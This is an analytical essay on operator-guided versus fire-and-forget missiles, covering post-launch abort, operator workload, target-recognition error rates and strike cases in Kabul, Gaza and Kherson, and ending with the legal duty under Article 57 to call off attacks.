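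It was less uncanny than Clark suggested. He described the bridge as relatively long, but the committee gives Wenz's estimate of 50 metres. Passenger coaches are often about 25 metres long, so two could cover the whole bridge, and a 2,000-pound bomb at either end would endanger anyone still on board. This time the crew knew about the train before they launched, so they did not need to spot it in the last seconds.

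Amnesty International concluded that the second attack appeared to break the rule requiring attackers to cancel a strike when the expected civilian harm becomes excessive. The committee had "divided views" on whether the pilot or weapons officer had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate either bomb. It worked only from documents and tended to assume that NATO's public statements were honest, even though NATO had given general answers to its questions about specific incidents. Its recommendation against an investigation is therefore weak evidence that the crew had no choice.

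### Why a drone often shows more

A second camera can let the operator see the target in detail for much longer. Suppose a drone circles five kilometres from the target, carrying a telephoto camera whose pixels each cover 0.01 milliradians. Each pixel then covers five centimetres at the target for as long as the drone stays there. The missile's camera in the earlier example reaches that level of detail only 333 metres from the target, less than two seconds before impact.

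The drone's crew has a steady view of the target, as does a soldier holding a laser on it, and may have watched long enough to know whether children usually play there. The crew can also zoom out to look at the road, zoom back in and share the video with others.

A drone's crew can't see under a roof or into a car much better than anyone else, and cloud can block their view completely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rate communications delay as "significant" for unmanned aircraft, but not for crewed aircraft or soldiers on the ground. If one person watches the video and another guides the weapon, passing a warning between them takes more time.

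### Diverting a weapon after launch

Armed forces use such warnings to call off strikes in mid-flight. The US Department of Defense calls this post-launch abort, which it defines as deliberate action to make a precision weapon miss its target after release from an aircraft. Crews also call it a "shift cold". *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law*, an article by lawyers on the American legal website Just Security, reports that American and allied forces have used the practice in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that the Israeli Air Force uses it too.

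In the article's example, a commander approves a strike on an enemy leader who should be alone in an isolated area. The pilot checks that no civilians are present and releases the weapon. A drone's video then shows civilians walking into the area, and the pilot guides the weapon to a place where it should harm nobody.

The method mainly suits laser-guided weapons, especially Hellfire missiles fired from drones, because crews usually can't divert satellite-guided bombs. A Hellfire often has a warhead of less than 20 pounds. A large laser-guided bomb weighs 2,000 pounds, turns less sharply and has to land farther away because its explosion is bigger.

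Just Security gives flight times from under 30 seconds to over a minute, and notes that a longer flight gives civilians more time to arrive but also gives the operator more time to respond. Suppose a drone is watching throughout, and the operator needs six seconds to notice someone, react and move the weapon clear. The operator can then protect people who arrive in the first 14 seconds of a 20-second flight, or the first 54 seconds of a 60-second flight. In both cases, only those who arrive in the last six seconds cannot be protected. Without the ability to abort, people who arrive at any time in the flight are in danger, so the 60-second flight is three times as risky as the 20-second one. Post-launch abort is therefore most valuable on long flights, provided somebody has a clear view from the start.

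That condition is often not met. The operator needs live video that is unobstructed by cloud and sharp enough to show civilians. Someone also has to know the target's military value and who is at the new point of impact, and have the authority to give up the attack. If planners have time, they can choose safe places near the target beforehand where the operator can divert the weapon. Crews who attack targets that appear at short notice may know little about the area, and in a town there may be no empty place within reach. The diverted weapon could then kill people where it lands, and lawyers disagree about how the law should treat those deaths.

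The American close air support manual, as quoted by Just Security, calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" for "rare cases" and says planners should not present it to decision-makers as a viable way to reduce harm to civilians. According to the article, an abort can have unpredictable and dangerous results, and the time available is extremely short.

The doctrine requires a strike to be acceptable before launch without counting on an abort, which makes sense as a rule for planning. Suppose a commander would reject a strike because families often walk past the target. If the planners promise that the crew can divert the missile, the commander may approve the strike, and the families' safety then depends on a clear sky, a working link and a few seconds of the crew's attention. Nothing in the quoted passages stops a crew from attempting an abort if civilians appear anyway.

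Just Security does not say which edition it quotes. The wording probably dates from 2014 or later, because the 2014 edition lists guidance on post-launch abort among its additions. The wording may have changed in the 2019 edition, the newest one mentioned by ALSSA, a US military centre that develops procedures shared by the services.

The same manual makes it much easier to stop an attack before release. Anyone on the radio channel "can and should call an abort" if they think it necessary, and saying "abort" three times is normally enough. Controllers must also watch for civilians entering the area. The detailed rules for diverting weapons already in flight are usually classified, and there seems to be no public count of how often crews have tried it or how often it has worked.

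### What the drone showed in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. American forces had followed the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

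Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He said in November 2021 that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before launch, but that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. Those two minutes are about 18 times as long as the operator has to identify a vehicle in the missile-camera example. Because the people watching had not yet fired, they could have stopped the strike without a longer abort window.

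CNN reported in September 2021, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA warned the military when the missile was seconds from impact that civilians were likely to be in the area and that children might be in the car. If that account is right, the information existed in time to prevent the strike or perhaps divert the missile, but it reached the military too late to be useful.

The Johnson criterion gives the distance at which a picture contains enough detail for a particular judgement. It cannot predict whether observers will miss something the picture shows. The Kabul video apparently showed a child, but the observers were watching for a bomber and did not notice. A better picture would not have fixed their main mistake, which was about who the driver was.

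### One operator and several missiles

All these estimates assume that the operator is watching the right missile. With several in the air, that becomes less likely.

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation based on the Tomahawk cruise missile. They published the results in *Human Factors* in 2007 as *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles on two screens and had to redirect some of them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, so participants only had to decide which one should go where.

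With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies in which air traffic controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance drops significantly once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

That threshold suits camera-guided missiles less well than cruise missiles. If problems arise at random, an operator who is busy 70 percent of the time will be dealing with something else when seven out of ten of them begin. A Tomahawk controller may be able to finish that other task first, because the missile still has a long way to fly, but an operator who needs to notice a bus in the last 6.7 seconds doesn't have time to do so.

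Cummings also reported in 2004 that many participants in Tomahawk simulations became absorbed in answering text messages and neglected the missiles, even though they had been told to put redirecting the missiles first. The messages were meant to measure how much attention participants had to spare, but real operators also have messages to answer.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, looked at how waiting affects the number of drones one person can supervise. A simple estimate divides the time a drone can safely run alone by the time the operator spends on it, then adds one for the drone now receiving attention. If each drone can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs ten seconds of work, one person can handle 60/10 + 1 = 7. But the drone also waits while the operator finishes another task or fails to notice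 that it needs help. If that takes another ten seconds, the answer falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4. (These numbers are illustrative.)

In the simulation, including such waits cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. The number still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated system that ran by itself unless the operator stepped in. A missile locked on to its target works the same way, but it cannot circle while it waits, as a drone often can.

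These studies measured workload, mostly in tasks that allowed more time, and none asked people to look for civilians in the image from a missile's camera. Spotting a child in the last seconds of several flights at once is probably harder than anything Cummings and Guerlain's participants had to do, but their results don't show how many missiles one operator can safely handle.

Manufacturers' demonstrations do not supply one either. Al Defaiya's *Raytheon Demos Network-Enabled Tomahawk in Flight* (2015), which relays the maker's account, describes a test meant to show that controllers at several naval headquarters could redirect many missiles at once. One real Tomahawk circled until controllers in Bahrain sent it to a new aim point on an island off California, which it hit in a vertical dive. To save money, the test used computer simulations for the other missiles.

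## What a seeker or an operator can tell about a target

A sharper camera would not have shown the Americans who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul that he worked for an aid organisation.

An object's signature, the set of physical traits a sensor can measure, is often not enough to establish its legal status. For example, two identical lorries can have the same signature when one carries shells and the other carries flour.

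### What each can settle

The table gives rough judgements of what a seeker and two kinds of observer can find out about a target. Outside intelligence means information that doesn't come from the picture, such as intercepted calls, a report from a soldier nearby or a list of schools.

| Question | Seeker | Person watching the missile's picture | Person with outside intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
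| Is this a tank or a warship? | Usually, if its software stores the type | Usually, once the missile is close enough | Usually, and may also know whose it is |
| Is this pickup carrying rockets? | No | Only if the rockets are in view | Often, if somebody saw the loading |
| Is this man without a uniform a fighter? | No | Only if he is visibly fighting | Sometimes, if the information is right |
| Is this soldier wounded or surrendering? | No | Sometimes, from how he moves | Rarely, because it may have just happened |

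Even a tank can be hard to identify as friend or enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a perfect match with a stored T-72 shows the tank's model but not which army it belongs to.

The wounded soldier is the one case where outside intelligence may be a worse guide than the camera image. The law protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. A minute after being hit, a soldier still wears the same uniform and gives off much the same heat. A report from that morning that he belongs to an enemy unit is still correct, but is no longer enough to show that attacking him is lawful. Somebody has to see him crawling or raising his hands, but an operator relying on the missile's camera may have only two or three seconds in which a person is recognisable.

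An observer can also be right by luck. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives the example of a soldier who sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier had no good reason for it. Devitt then imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own recognition software, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its video and software left, she suggests, it may have to withdraw. Ukraine's last-mile drones continue their attack when they lose their link, although their pilots have already picked the target.

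Good outside intelligence takes time to gather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, an American data company, that searches within a chosen radius of a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the no-strike list, the US military's register of protected civilian sites. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone-location data and recent photographs. The tool could identify a school that looks like any other building from the air, but the checks have to happen before launch. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the magazine that in 2015 planners could need more than 45 days to get approval for a target in Syria, which he blamed on the restrictions they worked under.

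A crew or software can follow an order to turn a missile away whenever anyone appears beside the target just by detecting a person. Attacking someone requires more knowledge, because the crew needs grounds for believing that he is a fighter. Devitt considers a missile that aborts by itself when a child walks into the building it is about to hit, and thinks that preventing such harm "seems just". Software could react faster than an operator, and it wouldn't need to know who the child was. But it would also turn away from armed guards, and an enemy who learned of the rule could protect a target by standing people next to it.

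### Why a good match can be wrong half the time

Suppose recognition software correctly flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. How far a crew can trust a match depends on the base rate, the share of all the vehicles in view that are military. Take 10,000 vehicles in each of two places:

| | Front line, 90% military | Ordinary road, 5% military |
|---|---|---|
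| Military vehicles flagged | 8,550 of 9,000 | 475 of 500 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Share of matches that are right | 99% | 50% |

The software performs equally well in both places. On the road it produces as many false matches as true ones because it has 19 times as many civilian vehicles to be wrong about. In general, if *h* is the share of military vehicles it flags, *f* the share of civilian vehicles it flags and *p* the base rate, the share of matches that are right is

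*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A crew that learned at the front to trust the software would be badly misled on the road. The RAF faced much the same problem with Brimstone.

An operator on the ordinary road who checks every match might approve 95 percent of the true ones, or about 451. If the operator also rejects 80 percent of the false ones, 95 civilian vehicles are still approved, and 83 percent of the approved targets are military. If the operator rejects only 20 percent of the false ones, 380 civilian vehicles are approved and 54 percent of the approved targets are military, which is hardly better than the software alone.

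The lower figure is the realistic one if the operator sees the same picture as the software. A long tube on the back of a civilian lorry, for example, may fool both the software and a person. An operator who catches 80 percent of errors in a test with ordinary civilian lorries could do much worse with those the software has already mistaken for military. To catch those, the operator needs different evidence, such as a view from another side or a call to somebody who knows the driver.

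Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5 percent would raise the share of correct matches on the ordinary road from 50 to 67 percent. Using the original software on a road where half the vehicles are military would raise it to 95 percent. Knowing where to search can therefore help more than a much better seeker. For the same reason, crews firing anti-ship missiles try to have only the intended ship in the seeker's view when it switches on.

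The 5 percent is an assumption, and the true figure for a particular seeker is hard to find because armed forces rarely publish it. Academic results look better, with researchers commonly reporting accuracy above 99 percent on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. But the images of each vehicle tend to share the same patch of ground, so software can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. Weijie Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that the background contributed substantially to the decisions of software trained on these images. In 2025 some of the same researchers released ATRNet-STAR, a much larger collection with 40 types of vehicle in more varied and cluttered scenes, because they considered MSTAR too clean a test. Accuracy figures from either collection also cover only the stored types of vehicle, and most vehicles on a real road may be of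 other types.

### When the operator trusts the machine

People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when they can check it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment for their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to events on its gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced the events. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally made mistakes.

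Students with an aid responded correctly to about 59 percent of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid responded correctly to about 97 percent of the same events, because they were watching the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice in about 65 percent of cases.

If an operator on the ordinary road approved 65 percent of the software's false matches, the approved targets would include about 309 civilian vehicles and 451 military ones, so 59 percent would be military. The exact figure means little, because students in a laboratory are a poor guide to trained soldiers. But the students had a reliable instrument that showed the aid was wrong, while an operator looking at a few dozen pixels of a lorry usually has nothing so clear.

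A colleague can also make the first wrong judgement, and later observers may then interpret everything they see as support for it. Two of the best-documented cases from Gaza are closer to this pattern.

### Oxygen tanks and rooftops in Gaza, 2008–09

Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009) investigated six Israeli drone strikes that killed 29 civilians, eight of them children, during the offensive in Gaza that began on 27 December 2008. One missile hit students waiting for a bus in the middle of Gaza City, and three hit children on rooftops. The group found no sign of fighters near any of the six strikes. It argued that the operators had time to look properly and hold their fire if in doubt, because none of the targets was moving fast. It added that operators could watch through the missile's camera and steer the missile away with a joystick.

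The last claim is less certain than the rest. Researchers found circuit boards and three-millimetre tungsten cubes, and concluded that the missile was most likely a Spike. They say one of the drones carries the Spike-MR. The ground-launched Spike-MR is normally fire-and-forget, with no link to the gunner, so unless the drone version differed, nobody could have diverted it after launch. The operators could still have decided not to launch.

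The strike with the best evidence hit a truck outside a metalworking shop near Jabalya on 29 December. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released video that it said showed men loading Grad rockets. They were loading oxygen tanks for welding. The shop's owner said his family wanted to save the tanks from looters after a bomb wrecked the rear wall. Human Rights Watch measured tanks that the family said it had moved that day and found them 1.62 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for a Grad. The men were laying their cargo across the truck, which was narrower than a Grad is long.

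Israel admitted the mistake the following April. The State of Israel's *The Operation in Gaza* (2009) says that the objects looked like Grads in size and shape, and that the men were loading them beside a known Hamas rocket workshop, near an area from which Hamas often launched rockets. It attributes the error to that location and denies any intent to attack civilians. It says four Hamas operatives and four civilians died. Human Rights Watch lists nine dead and found no evidence that any belonged to Hamas.

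The difference in length should have been visible. If each pixel covered five centimetres, as in the earlier example of a circling drone, a tank would be about 32 pixels long and a Grad about 57. The video shows the truck for more than two minutes. So the picture was probably clear enough to tell them apart, and the crew saw rockets because of intelligence about the neighbourhood. That intelligence may have been correct, but it only raised the odds that a truck there carried rockets and did not establish that this one did.

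Human Rights Watch's report names most of the witnesses it quotes, although the IDF dismissed it as the work of "unnamed and unreliable Palestinian sources", according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of the witnesses were relatives of the dead and might have kept quiet about any ties to Hamas. *Absolutely Wrong*, by NGO Monitor, which regularly criticises human rights organisations over Israel, calls the case "entirely speculative". The deaths, the fragments and the oxygen tanks are not speculation, but the criticism has some force on what the operators saw. Human Rights Watch reasons that cameras sharp enough to distinguish a child from an adult must have shown the children on the roofs, but the Kabul observers missed a child who was on their video. The Israeli drones recorded what their operators saw, so the IDF could have answered the question.

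A different kind of error killed members of the al-Daia family on 6 January 2009. Israel says it meant to bomb a weapons store and hit the house next door by mistake. Its forces fired warning shots at the family's roof but phoned their warning to the building with the weapons. An operator with a perfect picture of the al-Daia house would have seen the building assigned as the target. Only someone who compared the picture with the original intelligence could have noticed that the building was the wrong one.

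### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes destroyed three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, near Deir al-Balah in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The Australian government sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's response. He watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, which had no sound, and Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published his account.

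DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024) traces the mistake to a local guard on one of the aid trucks, who fired his weapon into the air. A brigade officer watching the drone video thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, two to four gunmen mixed with 15 to 20 people around the cars for about ten minutes. The officer and the brigade's chief of staff classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked to strike the cars. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close.

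As people got into the cars, a drone operator thought he saw a driver put a gun in one. The military later told reporters that the object appeared to have been a bag, according to Michigan Public (2024). The guards left in a separate vehicle and drove north. A drone followed them to another warehouse, where up to four gunmen got out and went inside. The brigade let them go because it had too little time to strike, and attacked the aid workers' cars instead.

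The missiles hit the three cars about two minutes apart. Two people survived the first strike and ran to the second car. Two survivors of the second strike reached the third car, and everyone in it died.

Binskin reports that the charity had given the IDF a list of its vehicles, photographs of the passengers and a planned route. Neither the brigade nor the drone operator received these details. The charity's logos were on the car roofs, but the drone's camera could not show them at night. Meanwhile, the Israeli office that coordinates aid was trying to reach the charity to ask about the armed men, and it seems to have kept sending messages after the first missile hit. The workers might have survived, even with the same camera, if the brigade or the drone operator had received a complete list.

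Israel Hayom (2024) reported that the army's rules require several visual reasons before a strike, and that a colonel had approved these strikes based on what one major saw in "grainy" video. Binskin found that the graininess probably came from editing and transmitting the short clip Israel showed diplomats. The brigade had a better picture, so poor video explains less of the mistake than early reports suggested.

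The parties disagree most about what the officers believed. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) says they were convinced the cars held armed Hamas operatives, and calls the strikes a grave mistake that broke its procedures. The IDF dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. The New Daily (2024) reported that Binskin concluded the IDF had not "knowingly or deliberately" attacked the charity. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, he found that the errors were made worse by confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

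World Central Kitchen rejects this account. Truthout's *Israeli Commander Says He’s “Not Sorry” For Ordering WCK Strike* quotes the charity as saying that the IDF knew its team was unarmed and had "full visual clarity" of marked vehicles. Nochi Mendel, the dismissed chief of staff who ordered the strike, says the drone crew confirmed an armed man in a car. He now also justifies the attack by alleging that the charity had links to Hamas, which the charity denies. Mendel says he learned of the supposed links only after the strike, so they could not have justified his decision at the time.

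Arab News' *Aid workers in Gaza killed by Israel due to guilt by association*, summarising interviews by The Guardian, describes a practice called "incrimination", in which officers extend suspicion of one person to those around him. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general, thought the later strikes followed from the first mistake, because anyone who escaped from a Hamas car into another one was also a target. An officer involved in the initial investigation disagreed, saying that once two unarmed people had climbed out, "you don't know whom you're striking". A third officer guessed that qualified colleagues would have fired the first missile 99 percent of the time, the second 90 percent and the third 80 percent, which, if roughly right, would mean the problem was not limited to Mendel.

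The second and third strikes were separate decisions, each with about two minutes to think. The video showed unarmed people running from a burning car, which should have cast doubt on the identification, but under Solomon's rule it counted as a reason to fire again.

In August 2026 Israeli military prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. They found serious failures but no "reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen* (2026). Britain, Canada and Australia called the decision shameful, and the charity again demanded an independent investigation. The military also said the convoy had left its agreed route, according to The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026). The change of route can't explain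 the strikes, because the head of Israel's inquiry had told Binskin that investigators discovered it only later and that it played no part.

### Deliberate attacks in Kherson

In both Gaza cases, the attackers aimed at the wrong target by mistake, according to their own side. A United Nations inquiry concluded that drone pilots could see that their targets in the Ukrainian city of Kherson and nearby towns were civilians, and attacked them for that reason.

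In May 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that since July 2024, Russian pilots across the Dnipro river had used small drones with live cameras to follow people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and had then dropped explosives on them or flown the drones into them. Some drones attacked ambulances. Nearly 150 civilians had died by the time of the report, according to Ukrainian official figures. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of them posted on Russian Telegram channels. It found that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025, it reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river's right bank.

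Russia denies deliberately attacking civilians and did not answer the commission's requests for information. It accuses Ukraine of similar attacks on civilians in occupied territory, which the commission said it could not properly investigate without access to the area. The finding about Kherson rests on months of attacks in which the pilot had a close view until the end. A pilot might mistake one cyclist for a soldier, but error is a poor explanation for so many attacks, especially when people on the attacking side then published the video.

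For these pilots, the camera and the link worked as designed. They let a pilot follow a particular person around a corner, which no fire-and-forget missile aimed at a tank could do. Operator control makes a weapon's effect depend more on what the operator wants. Civilians are in more danger from a sharper picture and a more reliable link if the operator wants to hit them.

### Whether operator guidance reduces civilian harm

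The argument for operator guidance is that an operator can divert a missile if civilians appear after launch. Israel says its forces diverted several missiles "moments before impact" in the 2008–09 offensive, and cites video of this. Human Rights Watch agrees that operators could divert missiles but says they did not do so often enough.

Israel's "several" cases don't give a rate, because Israel doesn't say how many guided missiles it fired from drones or how many times civilians appeared while a missile was in flight. It also doesn't say where the diverted missiles landed. An armed force has more reason to publish videos in which it spared people than videos in which it didn't. Human Rights Watch's cases are skewed the other way, because it looked for strikes that had killed civilians. Neither set of cases can show how often operator guidance helps.

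Comparing the two modes directly would be misleading because they are often used in different situations. The fire-and-forget Brimstone salvo at Sebha caused no reported harm to civilians, while the six drone strikes in Gaza killed 29 civilians. But the British crews were attacking armoured vehicles and the Israeli crews were attacking people in a crowded city, so the difference does not show that fire-and-forget is safer. Crews tend to choose operator guidance where civilians are close, so operator guidance may have a worse record even if it prevents many deaths. No published study seems to have compared the modes on similar targets in similar places.

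An abort helps only when the situation changes after launch or the operator notices a mistake. The officers who attacked the aid convoy in Gaza did not think they had made one, so a better abort button would not have changed the outcome, though having the convoy's details might have. Operator guidance is better suited to cases like the first bomb at Grdelica, where the train came into view during the bomb's flight.

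Confidence in aborting could cancel the benefit of being able to do it. Suppose a force launches 100 missiles, and civilians arrive during the flight in 4 of those attacks. If operators can divert half of those 4 missiles in time, civilians are in danger in 2 attacks. But if commanders rely on the abort and approve launches near busier streets, civilians might arrive in 8 attacks out of 100. Operators would then divert 4, leaving civilians in danger in the other 4, as many as with no abort at all. If operators succeed in only a fifth of cases, accepting a quarter more risk at launch is enough to cancel the benefit. American doctrine warns planners not to count on an abort, but there seems to be no public evidence on whether commanders anywhere take more risks because they have one.

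A force can also lose the benefit by launching more often. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, made a similar point about software that speeds up targeting, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed is in tension with the need to study who lives near a target. Launching more often can mean fewer decisions to hold fire, which statistics on aborted missiles leave out because nothing is launched. Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, described one such decision. In 2010 he and his wingman chose not to bomb buildings in an Afghan town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy, although he believed the rules allowed it. The convoy was not taking losses, and a more suitable aircraft arrived 15 minutes later.

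Armed forces could test the main claim with records they already hold. For every missile with a camera and a working link, they could count how often the operator diverted it because of civilians, how many seconds before impact, and what it hit instead. Each successful diversion is an attack that the same missile would have completed in fire-and-forget mode. They could also count how many missiles struck civilians whom an operator would have seen after losing their links. This second comparison would need care because jamming is heaviest around valuable targets. According to Human Rights Watch, the Israeli drones over Gaza recorded everything their operators viewed, so the video needed for at least the first count in that war should have existed since 2009.

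## The legal duty to call off an attack, and whether it requires a missile that can be stopped

An operator who sees a bus pull up beside the target may have a legal duty to divert the missile. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It covers an attack from planning to impact but does not mention cameras or data links. Lawyers disagree about whether a force that owns missiles it can stop must use them when civilians are near the target, and about where a crew may send a missile after diverting it.

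### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. It then sets specific duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics ("means and methods"), so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians;
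- hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. They must choose the target that endangers civilians least if several offer a similar advantage.

Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal case study from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, takes this definition from treaties on particular weapons.

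Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Killing 30 bus passengers to destroy one military lorry would probably be excessive, but killing one passer-by to destroy a launcher about to fire rockets at a town might not be. Even then, if moving the aim point two metres would spare the passer-by and still destroy the launcher, the duty of constant care is a strong reason to move it.

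These detailed rules apply to attacks that may harm civilians on land. For attacks at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that unwritten law certainly requires more. He was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. Still, the treaty is least detailed on attacks at sea, where missiles that search for their own targets have repeatedly hit the wrong ship.

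### Treaty, custom and the American manual

The treaty binds the states that have joined it, including Britain, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

*Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the customary rules, which repeat the treaty's duties of constant care and feasible precautions. Rule 19, on cancellation, differs slightly from the treaty. Under the treaty an attack "shall be cancelled", whereas under the customary rule the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel it. An operator whose link has failed would not break the customary rule by failing to divert the missile, and few lawyers would read the treaty as demanding the impossible.

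Michael Schmitt and Matthew King, who described the "shift cold" for Just Security, report that most states and experts regard the Article 57 precautions as customary law. They find the American position "somewhat unclear" on some details, but not on the duty to cancel an attack. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual (published by USNI News in LaGrone, 2015, *Document*) lists cancelling an attack when new information arises as an example of a feasible precaution. A 2016 update to the manual added that aircrews have "redirected a munition toward a different impact location" when civilians unexpectedly appeared.

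A further update in July 2023 dealt mainly with decisions before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes a revised passage on presuming that people are civilians and a new section on feasible checks of a target. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm and describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon has not published the text, so outsiders cannot check whether it changes the guidance on diverting weapons in flight.

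### Who has to call off the attack

The phrase "shall be cancelled" does not specify who must cancel an attack. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. If aircrew sent to bomb a command post find a red cross on the roof, they must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation, and they must not bomb without it. A missile operator with three seconds left has no time to ask, so under the same duty the operator must decide alone whether to divert the missile or carry on.

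The duty to call off an attack can fall on its planners. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had attacked vehicles in Yugoslavia several times, the planners began to doubt that such a large convoy was military. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the operation. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners might still be liable for not having those doubts before the first attack.

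Some lawyers object that a pilot or tank driver cannot judge whether civilian harm is excessive, because he sees only his part of a larger plan. Suppose planners want to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river. One bridge may look worthless to the crew attacking it, even though the plan fails if that bridge is left standing. Quéguiner accepts this but denies that crews can therefore leave all judgement to the planners. If a tank driver sees a crowd of refugees sheltering under the bridge, he must at least pause to let them leave or to ask for confirmation of his orders.

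Under the American manual, subordinates similarly may not, in general, cancel an attack because they disagree with the commander's view of proportionality, but they must report new information about civilians or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel the attack. For a missile operator, a bus that arrives after launch is new information, but the commander's estimate of the target's value is not. An operator who was never told that estimate will struggle to judge what harm is excessive.

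The phrase "becomes apparent" also sets a threshold. A warm dot on the screen nine seconds before impact does not make it apparent that a child is beside the target. If the dot becomes recognisable as a child only when it is too late to turn the missile away, the operator has not broken the rule. But a crew could not escape the duty by switching off the missile's video. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches the law of war, stresses that attackers must take account of changes on the ground and may not rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm.

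The person who knows about the civilians may also be unable to stop the missile. Schmitt and King apply the duty to people who control the weapon or have authority to order it diverted. If CNN's account of the Kabul strike is right, the CIA knew that children might be in the car while the military controlled the missile. The duty to cancel gives civilians little protection in such a case unless the force has arranged beforehand for warnings to reach the crew.

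### Must a force use a missile it can stop?

The argument that it must has three premises:

1. People who plan an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimise civilian harm.
2. The force has a missile that an operator can divert, and using it in this attack is feasible.
3. Near civilians, that missile can be expected to cause less civilian harm than one that nobody can divert.

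If all three hold, the force must use the missile it can stop.

The first premise comes almost word for word from Article 57, but lawyers have disputed its effect. Danielle Infeld argued in 1992 that no rule requires an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon, as long as the attack is proportionate. Quéguiner acknowledged in 2006 that most legal writing agreed with her, but the treaty favours his opposing reading because it lists the duty to minimise harm separately from the ban on excessive harm. Even if killing two civilians would not be excessive, an attack that does so fails the duty to minimise if another available weapon would do the same job without killing any.

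Quéguiner concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, even if they can afford them, but that states that own such weapons must use them when practically possible. He rejects the complaint that this holds rich states to a higher standard, because a duty to do what is feasible always depends on what each side can do.

He also answers the worry that states would avoid the duty by not developing precise weapons. He says they will develop them anyway, because they want precision for military reasons. This reply works less well for missiles an operator can stop. Accuracy helps the attacker in every strike, whereas an attacker who aborts to spare civilians loses the shot. The incentive to buy such missiles comes from the camera's other uses, such as finding a target behind a hill. A force that doesn't need those uses might well choose not to buy the missiles, to avoid the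 duty that comes with them.

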